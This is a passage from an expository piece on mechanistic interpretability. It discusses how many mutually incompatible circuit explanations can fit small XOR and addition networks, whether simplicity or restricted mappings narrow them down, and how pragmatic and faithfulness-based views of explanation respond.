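- They first looked for circuits that compute XOR on their own and then interpreted the neurons as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.
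- They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched their steps. Experiments that swapped internal states supported both algorithms perfectly, in a total of 159 different arrangements.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations under the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in this experiment had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

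A broader definition of a mechanism would remove some of this variety. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm in different parts of the network, while Makou and colleagues might count them as one mechanism. Part of the problem would remain, because two different algorithms also matched the same network.

Another reply is that XOR is too simple to test an explanation well. It has only four possible inputs, so a neuron can easily look like several different gates. Addition modulo 113 has thousands, which give a false explanation many more chances to fail. Consistent with this, networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits. They argue that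 anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that having one extra component is a good reason to dismiss a completely different algorithm.

A more general difficulty is that an algorithm can be matched to a network too easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses this result as a new form of the old philosophical worry that every physical system carries out every computation. For example, someone might claim that a Clock network adds in columns. A complicated enough mapping could extract both numbers from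 the circles, compute the carry itself, and present that carry as a step in the network's computation, even if the network never computed it.

Researchers usually guard against spurious matches by allowing only simple mappings, such as projections onto a few directions. The wave account of the first small transformer had little room for a spurious match, since its formula for the scores had only five adjustable weights. But restricting the mapping assumes that networks store information in simple directions. That assumption works well for small addition networks and less well for Gemma, where the waves researchers can see have only a small effect on the answer.

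Researchers can also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to support prediction or control. On this view, researchers can use waves to steer a language model's sums and use heuristics to predict which neurons it needs for a particular sum, without deciding which account is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require more of an explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so an account can be more or less faithful to the model whatever its practical value.

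For addition, the two views usually lead to the same next experiment, which is to find sums on which the candidate explanations predict different behaviour. The views differ on what to do next only if no such sums exist. Méloux and colleagues mention a well-known example of this situation from classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

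Non-identifiability is a more serious problem for the rule that each mechanism should have its own phenomenon. Under that rule, researchers would have to know which of some 45,000 explanations of the XOR network is correct before they could say what the network does. Colaço's standard requires them only to describe the behaviour's features and the conditions under which it occurs. They can meet it by saying that the network adds modulo 2 on all four pairs of inputs, which is true whichever explanation is correct.
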